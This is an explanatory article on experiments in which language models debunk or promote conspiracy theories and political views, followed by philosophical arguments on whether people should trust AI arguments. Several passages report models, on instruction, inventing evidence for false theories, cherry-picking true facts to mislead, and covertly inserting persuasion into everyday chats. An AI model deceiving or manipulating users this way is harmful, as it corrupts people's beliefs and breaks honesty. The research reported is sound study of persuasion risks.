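# What AI debunking and persuasion experiments imply for resisting AI arguments

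## How the experiments work and the question they raise

AI persuasion experiments measure how much a conversation with a language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, changes what people believe. Since 2024, psychologists and political scientists have run them on conspiracy theories, government policies, election candidates and moral judgments. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) set a pattern that many later studies follow.

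A participant might think that NASA staged the moon landings. The researchers ask for a conspiracy theory the participant finds credible and the evidence for it, and the participant types a few lines about a flag that seemed to wave. A model condenses the answer into one sentence, the focal belief, which the participant might rate 80 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assign three in five participants to discuss their theory with a model (GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 study) instructed to talk them out of it. These participants know that they are talking to an AI. The model receives each person's theory, reasons and rating, so its first reply can explain that a rod along the top edge held the flag out. After three rounds of messages, which take about eight minutes on average, the participant rates the same sentence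 again. The researchers ask for the rating again after ten days and after two months. A shift that still shows in those later ratings is a durable change.

In this kind of conversation, called debunking, the model argues against a belief that the evidence does not support. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also had the model argue for the conspiracy theory, which they call bunking. They recruited people who were unsure about a theory, so that their belief could move in either direction. Political scientists use the same setup for policy questions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had models argue about a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status, and measured agreement on a five-point scale.

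### Why the studies need a comparison group

Suppose the believer in staged moon landings ends at 66. Some of that 14-point drop might have happened without any argument.

Belief ratings can fall without any persuasion because they vary partly by chance. The conspiracy studies keep only people whose first rating was 50 or higher, a group that includes more people whose ratings were pushed up by chance than pushed down. When people rate the belief again, these chance errors even out and the average falls, an effect called regression to the mean. To measure it, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had a control group chat with an AI about cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system. Belief in the focal conspiracy fell 1.4 points in that group and 14.6 points in the debunking group, so the effect is small over a few minutes.

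The control group matters more over weeks. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, surveyed their participants again about five weeks after the conversation and estimate that only about half of the original effect remained. Average belief in the debunking group had gone from 82.3 to 67.4 and then back up to 70.3, so four-fifths of the drop had lasted, but the estimate is lower because belief in the control group had also fallen in the meantime.

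Reflecting on a belief can also weaken it. In *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) asked some participants to reflect on their reservations about a conspiracy theory they believed, with no AI and no new facts, and their belief ratings fell. Ratings also fell among people who reflected on everyday claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Because Meyer and colleagues selected conspiracy believers who started between 6 and 9 on a scale of 0 to 10, regression to the mean may account for part of the drop, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate it from the effect of reflection.

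Asking the same question twice has a milder side effect, since people may stick to their first answer to look consistent. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six survey experiments on 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether people answered once or twice. Asking twice shrank the measured effects slightly, on average, but it also removes a lot of noise. By an earlier calculation they cite, a study that needs about 1,000 people to detect a small effect when the question is asked once may need only 200 to 600 when it is asked twice.

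Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer to please them, which is called an experimenter demand effect. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes from recent tests that the influence of this effect is probably limited. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) tried to induce it by telling participants the hypothesis, in studies with more than 12,000 people, but this did not change their answers.

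Rabb and colleagues' debunking study tested whether participants reported less belief just to please the researchers. One group received no arguments, only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, which gave anyone eager to please a clear cue. The debunking chat lowered belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did, and by 9.3 points more than the statement did. A wish to please could therefore explain roughly 4 of the 13 points, unless a long conversation makes people more eager to please than a short statement does.

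Some studies omit the unrelated chat. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues compared debunking directly with bunking because earlier control groups had barely changed. Any drift common to both groups doesn't affect the difference between them, but it does affect each group's own change, so their finding that debunking and bunking were about equally strong relies on those earlier controls.

### From two ratings to an effect size

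In an invented study, two hundred believers talk with a debunking model and two hundred others chat about pets. Their average ratings are these:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking chat | 80 | 66 | −14 |
| Chat about pets | 80 | 78 | −2 |

The treatment effect is the change in the persuaded group minus the change in the comparison group, or −14 − (−2) = −12 points. To compare this effect with one measured on a different scale, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around the average. If the starting ratings had a standard deviation of 16, the size of the standardized effect, written d, is 12 / 16 = 0.75. Some papers report g, which is d with a small correction for sample size.

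The same 12 points in a sample with a standard deviation of 30 would give a d of only 0.4, although the model had moved people just as far. Conspiracy studies tend to have small standard deviations because they admit only people who rate their belief at 50 or above, which limits starting ratings to half the scale. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it, when ratings could fall below 50. Costello and colleagues divided their 10.9-point drop by the average of the two and got 0.54. Dividing by the starting figure alone would have given 0.70. A large d in a study of committed believers therefore partly reflects the rule for selecting participants.

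Political studies also report effects in other units. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives three measures of the effect of a single openly persuasive chat about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chat moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, which was 0.49 points on a five-point scale and 21 percentage points on a hypothetical ballot.

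"Percentage points" can mean two things. Chen and colleagues use them for the change in the share of people who support a policy, while *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) uses them for the shift in average agreement. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale counts as one new supporter on the first measure and adds ten points to the second. Someone who moves from 60 to 90 adds thirty points to the second measure but nothing to the first, because they already supported the policy. The 2024 conspiracy study's well-known figure of about 20 percent is a percentage of the starting belief, so it amounts to fewer than twenty points on the scale.

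An average also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, among participants who received the debunking, 23 percent of those who began above the midpoint of the belief scale ended below it, compared with 1.5 percent in the control group. Most participants still leaned toward their theory afterward.

### Moving, moving toward the truth, moving for good reasons

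A treatment effect shows that people changed their views. To tell whether they moved toward the truth, a researcher needs to know, from outside the experiment, whether the belief being studied is true. That is easy to establish for the moon landings. But the right level for the minimum wage depends on values as well as evidence, so a study of such an issue can usually show only that people changed their views.

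It is harder to establish whether people changed their minds for good reasons. A good reason here is evidence bearing on the claim, rather than fluency, flattery or simply being contradicted by a confident-sounding AI. Researchers test this indirectly, by removing parts of the conversation and checking whether the effect remains.

These three can occur separately. One participant in the study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues was unsure whether the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behavior, and initially rated their belief at 49. GPT-4o, instructed to argue for the theory, presented invented evidence, and the rating rose to 99. A second conversation, in which the model rebutted the false claims, lowered it to 10. Both conversations changed the participant's belief substantially, but only the second made it more accurate.

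People can also move toward the truth without good reasons. In one condition of *Just the Facts*, the model was told to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument. It stated that the theory was false, then used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary debunking chat. About a point of the 3.8 may be regression to the mean, and one could argue that a well-informed model's assertion is itself some evidence, even without support. But these participants' beliefs became more accurate after they heard almost none of the facts that show the theory is false.

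The most awkward case is when the reasons look good but the conclusion is wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues repeated the bunking experiment but told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated fact-checker rated the model's claims 85.6 out of 100 for accuracy on average, up from 67.5 without the instruction, and classed 5.9 percent of them as plainly false. Belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. The remaining false claims may have caused some of this rise. But a model can also mislead by picking only the true statements that favor one side, and a participant who checked the model's statements would have found most of them correct.

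### Survey conversations and older models

The standard survey experiment measures the effect of a persuasive conversation once it takes place. To compare that with everyday use, Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip arguments about universal basic income into people's ordinary chats for eight weeks, wherever the subject fit. Views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, and four in ten participants never encountered the subject. Survey experiments are therefore a poor guide to how far chatbots sway a public that seldom talks politics with them, but they are suited to measuring the effect on a person who already has the argument on the screen.

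Most published experiments also used models older than those in use in December 2026, so their results are limited evidence of how persuasive current models are. The 2024 conspiracy study used GPT-4 Turbo, Rabb and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the earlier political experiments that Chen and colleagues list used GPT-3, GPT-4 and models of similar age. An earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. When Chen and colleagues tested four newer models in August 2025, the models raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's video.

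The same tactic can also affect models differently. An instruction to argue with information made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more persuasive and GPT-4.1 much less persuasive. Models also differ in their willingness to promote a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o tried to do so in 97 percent of bunking conversations, whereas Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused.

The findings about people are more likely to still hold. Debunking worked about equally well with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, and people whom GPT-4o could argue into a falsehood have no obvious protection against a more capable model that will argue for one. In a separate survey experiment with newer models, Velez and colleagues found that one conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. The older effect sizes are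 best read as evidence that AI can change people's beliefs, and as weak evidence of how much it would change them now.

### The question

The believer in staged moon landings and the participant whose belief in chemtrails rose from 49 to 99 each read a strong argument from an AI and could not find a flaw in it. A person in either situation would find it hard to tell which one they were in. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants rated the bunking model's arguments as somewhat stronger than the debunking model's, 4.1 against 3.8 out of 5, and thought the two about equally unbiased. Should someone who cannot find a flaw in an AI's argument update, refuse to, or update only under certain conditions?

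Trust is the position that people should treat an AI's argument like anyone else's and change their beliefs as far as its evidence warrants. Its defenders cite the debunking results, in which factual argument accounted for most of the effect and beliefs became more accurate.

Discounting is the view that people should give little weight to an argument they cannot check, however convincing, when its source could have argued the other side just as convincingly. It extends to AI what the blogger Scott Alexander called epistemic learned helplessness, the practice of not being persuaded by arguments one cannot refute.

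Under conditional trust, whether a person should update on an AI's argument depends on circumstances such as who instructed the model, whether anything holds it to accurate claims, and whether the person can check the evidence without its help. The person should update when these circumstances are favorable and hold back when they are unfavorable or unknown.

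## The case for trusting AI arguments that follow the evidence

The case for trust starts from an explanation of why people keep false beliefs. Psychologists have often traced conspiracy beliefs to needs that facts don't satisfy, such as the need to feel in control, certain or special. In 2024, Costello and colleagues suggested a simpler explanation, that believers may be hard to persuade because they "simply have not been given good enough counterevidence".

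Two people can hold the same theory for different reasons. One may doubt the official account of September 11 because of how the towers fell, and another because of warnings the government received beforehand. A leaflet about how heat weakens steel would address only the first person's doubts. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. A language model can respond to each person's reasons and cover more theories than any human expert could. One participant, who had believed in a secret society called the Illuminati, described the chat as "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense". In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, Costello said the results give "cause for optimism about individual people's propensity and willingness to update their beliefs".

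A defender of trust can build on these findings in four steps:

1. Facts and reasoning changed people's minds in the debunking conversations.
2. Those facts were accurate.
3. People who changed their minds were therefore responding rationally to evidence.
4. People should therefore let AI arguments of this kind change their minds.

Costello and colleagues argue that people respond to good evidence when they get it. They do not advise trusting AI, and they warn in their 2024 paper that the same models, without safeguards, could talk people into false beliefs. Anyone who cites this work to defend trusting AI arguments that follow the evidence is adding their own claim about what people ought to do.

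### The 2024 experiments

The first of the two experiments included 1,055 Americans, 72 percent of whom described a conspiracy theory they believed. The second included 2,286, of whom 65 percent did. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before naming their own. The list might have suggested answers to them, so Costello and colleagues left it out of the second.

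In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (d = 1.15). By the end, 27 percent of the debunking group were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference between the groups was 12.3 points (d = 0.79). Belief in the debunking group fell by 21 percent of its starting level in the first experiment and 19 percent in the second. Earlier attempts to counter conspiracy theories, many with somewhat different aims, had an average effect of only g = 0.16.

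Ten days and two months after the first experiment, average belief in the debunking group was still within a point of its level right after the conversation. About 14 percent of people did not return, and they might have been the ones who went back to their old view. Even if all of them had, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Other debunking effects have faded faster. For example, the one that Rabb and colleagues measured for antisemitic theories roughly halved in five weeks.

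Belief fell less among people who were more invested in a theory. Among those who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, it fell by 5.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). Belief did fall for politically charged theories, by 10.6 points for fraud in the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 for theories about the COVID-19 pandemic.

Belief in theories that the conversation didn't cover also fell. Across the 15 well-known theories, average belief dropped by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the debunking group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. For theories that participants had believed at the start, belief dropped by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group.

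This spillover is harder to attribute to facts, because participants had received none about the other theories. Some may have drawn a general lesson that counts against many theories, such as that thousands of people cannot easily keep a secret for fifty years. Others may simply have become inclined to rate any conspiracy theory lower.

In the second experiment, the debunking chat made people more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. People only reported what they intended to do, and their willingness to join a protest supporting the theory did not change significantly.

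### Errors in the data and later replications

*Science* published the study in September 2024. In May 2026 the researchers told the journal about errors, and in June it issued an editorial expression of concern, which alerts readers to a problem while the journal evaluates it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not screen participants the way the paper described, and that a mistake in merging code added stray rows to the public data. Readers therefore had trouble reproducing some of the reported values.

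The researchers gave *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. "None of the findings or conclusions will change," Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

On September 29, 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released the corrected data as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The primary analyses now cover 2,044 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, whereas the paper reported 2,190 participants. The revised abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20 percent, that the effect persisted over two months and that it spread to other conspiracy theories. As of early December 2026, *Science* does not appear to have published a final correction.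 The detailed figures above come from the original paper and remain provisional.

Other data now support the finding too. Political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Later studies that compared debunking with an unrelated chat found differences of about 8 to 13 points, which is smaller than the first experiment's 16.8 points but still substantial.

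Results from the public are less informative. The researchers opened a website, DebunkBot, where anyone can have the same kind of conversation. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, found that 61 percent of the people who finished a conversation became less certain of their theory, 23 percent did not change and 17 percent became more certain. The site has no control group, and its visitors are mostly highly educated Democrats. Some never believed their theory, since 6 percent rated it at zero both before and after.

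### What changed people's minds

A debunking chat offers more than facts. The replies are long and polite, they praise the participant's openness, and a person may think of a machine as neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues removed such features one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 believers. The average falls in belief, in points out of 100, were these:

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Participants | Fall in belief |
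|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4) | Standard debunking chat | 333 | 10.9 |
| 1 | Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| 1 | Researchers present the chat as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| 1 | Model aims to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| 1 | Model keeps its replies as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 |
| 1 | Rated statement leaves out the participant's evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
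| 1 | Participants rate their belief before listing their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| 1 | Model persuades without facts or arguments | 129 | 3.8 |
| 2 (GPT-5.2) | Standard debunking chat | 336 | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, no conversation | 364 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Chat about an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 |

Two of these versions check the measurement. In one, the rated statement left out the participant's evidence for the belief. If the statement were "NASA staged the moon landings, as the waving flag proves," a participant could lower the rating by giving up on the flag while still believing in the hoax. Belief fell just as far when the evidence was left out. In the other version, participants rated the belief before writing out their evidence, because writing it out can expose gaps and may shift the rating. The change in order made no detectable difference.

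The short replies reduced belief at least as much as the standard ones, even though they contained about half as many words and a third fewer factual claims. The effect evidently did not depend on giving people more text than they could answer.

Most groups in the first experiment had only about 130 people, so it could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, which is more than half the whole effect. The results show that no one of these features was essential, but any of them might still contribute. Disclosing the AI's aim reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with a plausible range from a 6-point reduction to a 2-point increase. The single message had an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 percent.

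Removing facts and arguments from the chat made a detectable difference. Among people who began above the midpoint, only 6 percent ended below it, compared with 17 percent after the standard chat. The stripped-down chats contained fewer than one specific empirical claim on average, while the standard chats contained about 13.

However, the instruction to avoid facts also led the model to ask participants, in 91 percent of its opening messages, to think about the people affected by the events. Someone who asks about falling towers and gets a story about grief may feel dismissed, which could have weakened the effect further. Because the instruction removed facts, source citations and precise detail together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

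Costello and colleagues also used a model to rate the AI's opening messages on 16 persuasive strategies. Each standard deviation increase in factual rebuttal was associated with a 4.9-point larger fall in belief, and the same increase in citing sources and experts with a 3.2-point larger fall. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. These correlations could arise because believers who give specific evidence offer the model more to rebut and may also be more willing to reconsider.

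After the first experiment, the researchers asked participants to explain in a sentence or two why the AI had or had not persuaded them. Among the 584 people whose belief fell, most credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. The 474 whose belief stayed the same or rose often complained of shallow answers or too little evidence, and some thought the AI was biased. These accounts fit the other results, but they are weak evidence by themselves because people do not always know why they changed their minds and are likely to give reasons that sound respectable.

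### Whether it matters that the speaker is an AI

People might also have changed their minds because they defer to machines. In a pooled analysis of 2,594 people from three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the effect was about two points larger for each additional point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. People with low trust still moved 10.7 points more than the control group, so deference can explain only part of the result.

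Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether an AI's persuasiveness depends on what people think they are talking to. GPT-4o argued with 955 people. About half had named a conspiracy theory they believed, and the rest had named another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and varied whether the model wrote in a more human style. Neither change made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5.

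An "expert" does not have to be human. Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent later described the speaker in ways that showed they thought it was a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

A stronger deception produced a different result. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people in the United States and Britain who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote every reply, under the same instructions for all participants, but some thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make this believable, the researchers delayed the replies, added occasional spelling mistakes and ran the study only during office hours.

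Compared with an unrelated chat, belief fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought they were talking to a human. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers dropped 87 people who doubted that the speaker was human, which may explain part of the gap. Those who remained may have been more trusting than the people in the AI group, who were not screened this way.

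Neither study supports the idea that debunking works because people defer to machines. Ballot and colleagues predicted that labeling replies as AI would make them more persuasive, but replies written in the same way moved people almost twice as far when they seemed to come from a person. This also complicates the claim that facts changed people's minds, since participants were judging the speaker as well as the argument.

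### How accurate the facts were

There is less evidence that the facts were accurate. In 2024, Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo had made in example conversations about the 11 main groups of conspiracy theories. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading, and found no liberal or conservative bias.

This is a good result from a small sample. If 2.3 percent of the model's claims had been false, a random sample of 128 would still have contained no false ones about one time in twenty. A standard conversation with GPT-4 in *Just the Facts* contained about 26 claims, so at that rate nearly half of such conversations would contain at least one false one. The 128 claims were also not a random sample, because they came from conversations the researchers had picked as representative.

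*Just the Facts* analyzes far more claims, about 58,000, but sorts them by kind rather than by accuracy. Specific empirical claims made up 47 percent of the distinct claims across all versions of the first experiment, and 37 percent in the debunking conversations of the second. Many of the rest were background, such as the statement that John F. Kennedy and his presumed killer were taken to the same hospital. Some were arguments from plausibility, which a reader can judge without looking anything up, whereas most readers have to look up a figure for the temperature of the steel in the World Trade Center or take it on trust.

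The main facts about the theories people usually name are well documented, and a capable model is likely to get most of them right. The premise is therefore reasonable for these conversations, but it may not hold for subjects that are less well documented or for a model with different instructions.

### From accurate facts to good reasoning

People respond rationally to evidence when strong evidence changes their beliefs a lot, weak evidence changes them a little, and evidence they have reason to think is false doesn't change them at all.

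People changed their views much more when they received facts and arguments than when they received stories. In follow-up data from the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues found that debunking had a larger effect on people who said they revise their beliefs when the evidence changes. The effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in their score on a questionnaire. Participants filled it in about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because the AI had changed their minds. But the debunking and control groups gave similar answers, which makes that less likely.

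People also didn't change their beliefs drastically. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, so the typical participant went from thinking a theory very likely to thinking it fairly likely. When the evidence plainly contradicts a theory, a defender of trust can fairly say that people gave the AI's facts too little weight.

But these experiments compare arguments that contain facts with arguments that don't. To test whether people are rational, they would have to check whether people respond differently to true and false claims. Someone who reads that a rod held up the flag on the moon, and sees that this explains the photograph, has a better reason than before to doubt that the landing was faked. Another person might reach the same conclusion by luck, because they would have accepted an invented explanation just as readily. Both would give the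 same ratings of belief before and after a debunking chat.

The researchers also chose the model's side in advance. Dollman reprints the instructions from the public DebunkBot site, under which the model must try to persuade visitors to stop believing the "epistemically fraught belief" they have named. When Dollman named the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which experts still debate, the model argued against it too. In the experiments, the AI's arguments followed the evidence largely because the researchers had it argue against theories that the evidence contradicts.

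Evidence on how people respond to true and false claims must come from elsewhere. In the 2024 study, the few people who named a real conspiracy showed no significant drop in belief. The bunking experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues raised belief in false theories.

### From the experiments to other AI arguments

No experiment can establish by itself that people should let such arguments change their minds, because that requires weighing the risk of accepting a bad AI argument against the risk of keeping a false belief that a good one would have corrected.

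The debunking studies and the label experiment by Ballot and colleagues each give a measure of the second error. People in the control groups of *Just the Facts* and the 2024 study received no counterevidence and stayed almost as confident in their theories as before. In the label experiment, participants who knew the speaker was an AI moved 5.9 points less than those who thought it was human. If the arguments were sound, and if the gap reflects the label rather than differences in who remained in each group, wariness of AI kept the participants who knew further from the truth.

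A defender of trust can add that people already rely on facts they have not checked, such as a doctor's account of a test result or an encyclopedia's date for a battle. Someone who rejected every claim they could not verify would learn very little. If a model's factual record is as good as that of other sources a person relies on, that person needs a reason to treat the model's arguments more harshly. Costello and colleagues found that people responded to the content even when they knew the AI wanted to change their minds, which suggests that a good argument can still persuade when its aim is disclosed.

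This reasoning has a narrow version and a broad one. The narrow version covers a model that corrects a well-documented falsehood with mostly accurate facts. The experiments support trust in that case, and *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tests the same approach on theories about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump, only days after it happened. The broad version covers any AI argument that appears to follow the evidence. To rely on the narrow version, a person has to know already that the evidence contradicts their belief, and then they have little need for the argument.

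## The case for discounting arguments you cannot refute

A person who doesn't know where the evidence points has to judge an AI's argument largely by how convincing it is. People who favor discounting think convincingness is often a poor guide to whether an argument is correct.

Scott Alexander described the problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), long before chatbots could argue well. The version he reposted in 2019 begins with a friend's complaint that many people lack the skill of believing arguments, meaning that they hear a valid argument and still don't accept its conclusion. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea.

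His reason came from reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory of the ancient world, when he was young. It seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly bring himself to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he couldn't believe he had been so foolish. Then the replies to the rebuttals won him back, and he changed his mind several more times.

Alexander escaped by reading other unorthodox writers. Different theories traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each seemed practically proven, yet they contradicted one another. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He didn't want to spend thirty years studying the Near East, so he decided to believe what professors of archaeology believe. If someone offers him a brilliant new theory of the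 Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but still won't believe it.

Alexander also puts this in terms of probability. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that a claim is true. The strength of evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose 90 percent of false theories about ancient history convince him. True theories can't convince him more than 100 percent of the time, so the ratio is at most 100/90, or about 1.1. Being convinced could then raise his estimate for a theory from 10 percent to only about 11 percent. A reader this easy to convince would be only slightly off if he didn't change his estimate at all.

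### How far Alexander takes the policy

Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, except against "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He thinks people with little education should be more cautious, because a politician, a dishonest businessman or a charming partner could argue them into anything. They protect themselves by rejecting any belief that sounds weird. He admits that this can also lead them to reject true beliefs, since in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

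He also describes how doctors handle the problem. They tend to ignore exciting new studies, many of which turn out to be wrong, and wait for institutions to evaluate the evidence and tell them what to conclude. But Alexander is glad that some people never learn this caution, because although they are more likely to fall for a bad theory, only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false.

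The essay is one person's recollection, so it can't show how common his experience is. But participants in the first bunking experiment also rated arguments for conspiracy theories at least as highly as arguments against them. Alexander needed several authors to hear every side, but a reader can now get equally fluent cases for and against a claim from one model in a few minutes.

### Knowing that an argument must be wrong

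Alexander ignores some arguments because he distrusts his own judgment. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), the philosopher Jeremy Fantl instead defends ignoring them on the grounds that people can know their own views are right.

For Fantl, a person is open-minded toward an argument only if they are willing to lose confidence in their own view after spending time on the argument, finding each step compelling and failing to find a flaw. Fantl calls such an argument "apparently flawless", even when its conclusion is plainly false.

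Some apparently flawless arguments clearly shouldn't persuade anyone. A student who reads a trick proof that 1 equals 0 knows that it is wrong before noticing that one step divides by zero. A murderer who learns that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon may have no idea how they got there, but still knows who committed the murder. Fantl extends the point to controversial subjects such as vaccines, global warming and the existence of God. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, sets out the argument in three steps:

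1. People can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true while facing an apparently flawless argument against it.
2. People who know something should do whatever that fact is a decisive reason for doing. If they know that a glass contains petrol, they shouldn't drink from it.
3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion.

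Suppose someone knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing John F. Kennedy. They can infer that any argument to the contrary is misleading, and by Fantl's reasoning they shouldn't let it reduce their confidence.

Fantl argues that a person can still know something after meeting an argument against it that they can't refute. Clever people on each side of a controversy work hard to produce convincing arguments, often with methods that outsiders can't assess, so a person should expect to meet some arguments they can't answer, even against things they know. Stoutenburg's review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* compares this to coin tosses. Two heads in a row are little evidence that a coin is biased, because a fair coin often lands that way.

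A lack of expertise can therefore help people keep true beliefs when they meet misleading arguments. Someone with no training in statistics should expect misleading statistical arguments to look sound, so finding a statistical argument convincing is weak evidence that it is sound. A statistician who finds no flaw in the same argument has a stronger reason to reconsider their view.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Fantl gives the wrong explanation of how people can still know something despite an argument they can't refute. In the reviewer's view, a reader who can't answer a logician's case against the law of non-contradiction may still know that the law holds, but only because they have reason to think most expert logicians reject that case. The reviewer adds that a reader who is easily fooled by arguments against a belief may be just as easily fooled by arguments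 for it.

Fantl's précis contains a partial reply. An amateur who has only the argument can presume that an expert would find its flaw, provided that the amateur's original belief has strong support of a kind the amateur can judge. Learning that experts cannot find the flaw is new evidence, and the amateur may then no longer know that the belief is true. This reply helps with firsthand knowledge, such as the murderer's memory. On most questions of science or history, though, the amateur's strongest support is expert agreement, so the reviewer's explanation fits those cases better.

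### The dogmatism paradox

Fantl's conclusion resembles one that most philosophers regard as a mistake. Saul Kripke presented it as a paradox in a 1972 lecture, and Gilbert Harman published a version the following year. The argument is that anyone who knows a claim is true also knows that evidence against it is misleading. People should disregard evidence they know is misleading, so once they know something, they may disregard all future evidence against it.

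The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* uses a parked car to illustrate the problem. The owner knows the car is in the parking lot, but Doug, a reliable colleague, reports seeing one just like it being towed away. The owner reasons that, since the car is in the lot, Doug's report must be misleading. The same reasoning would let the owner dismiss a call from the towing company, and even their own failure to find the car.

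Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Before Doug speaks, the owner knows where the car is and can infer that any report to the contrary would be misleading. After Doug speaks, the owner no longer knows where the car is, and so can no longer infer that Doug's report is misleading.

Most epistemologists accept this reply, but it leaves two gaps. First, some evidence is too weak to destroy knowledge but still seems to deserve some weight. Someone who knows that a coin is fair may still know it after a short run of heads, yet it seems dogmatic to ignore the run. Second, as Kripke pointed out, a quick-thinking dogmatist can avoid the evidence while they still have the knowledge, for example by refusing to open a conversation with a debunking model.

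One response to Kripke draws on a result by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that gathering evidence is the best policy when it takes almost no resources. But Good's proof assumes that people will weigh the evidence correctly. Alexander's experience with Velikovsky is a reason to doubt this, and a person who expects to be fooled may do better not to gather more evidence.

Another response is that people should base decisions on probabilities rather than let knowledge settle what they do. In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Salow says the best existing solutions take this approach. If someone is 97 percent sure of a claim, the remaining 3 percent leaves room for contrary evidence to matter, whether or not they count as knowing it. Salow thinks abandoning knowledge as a guide is an overreaction, but this response would explain why even weak evidence deserves some weight.

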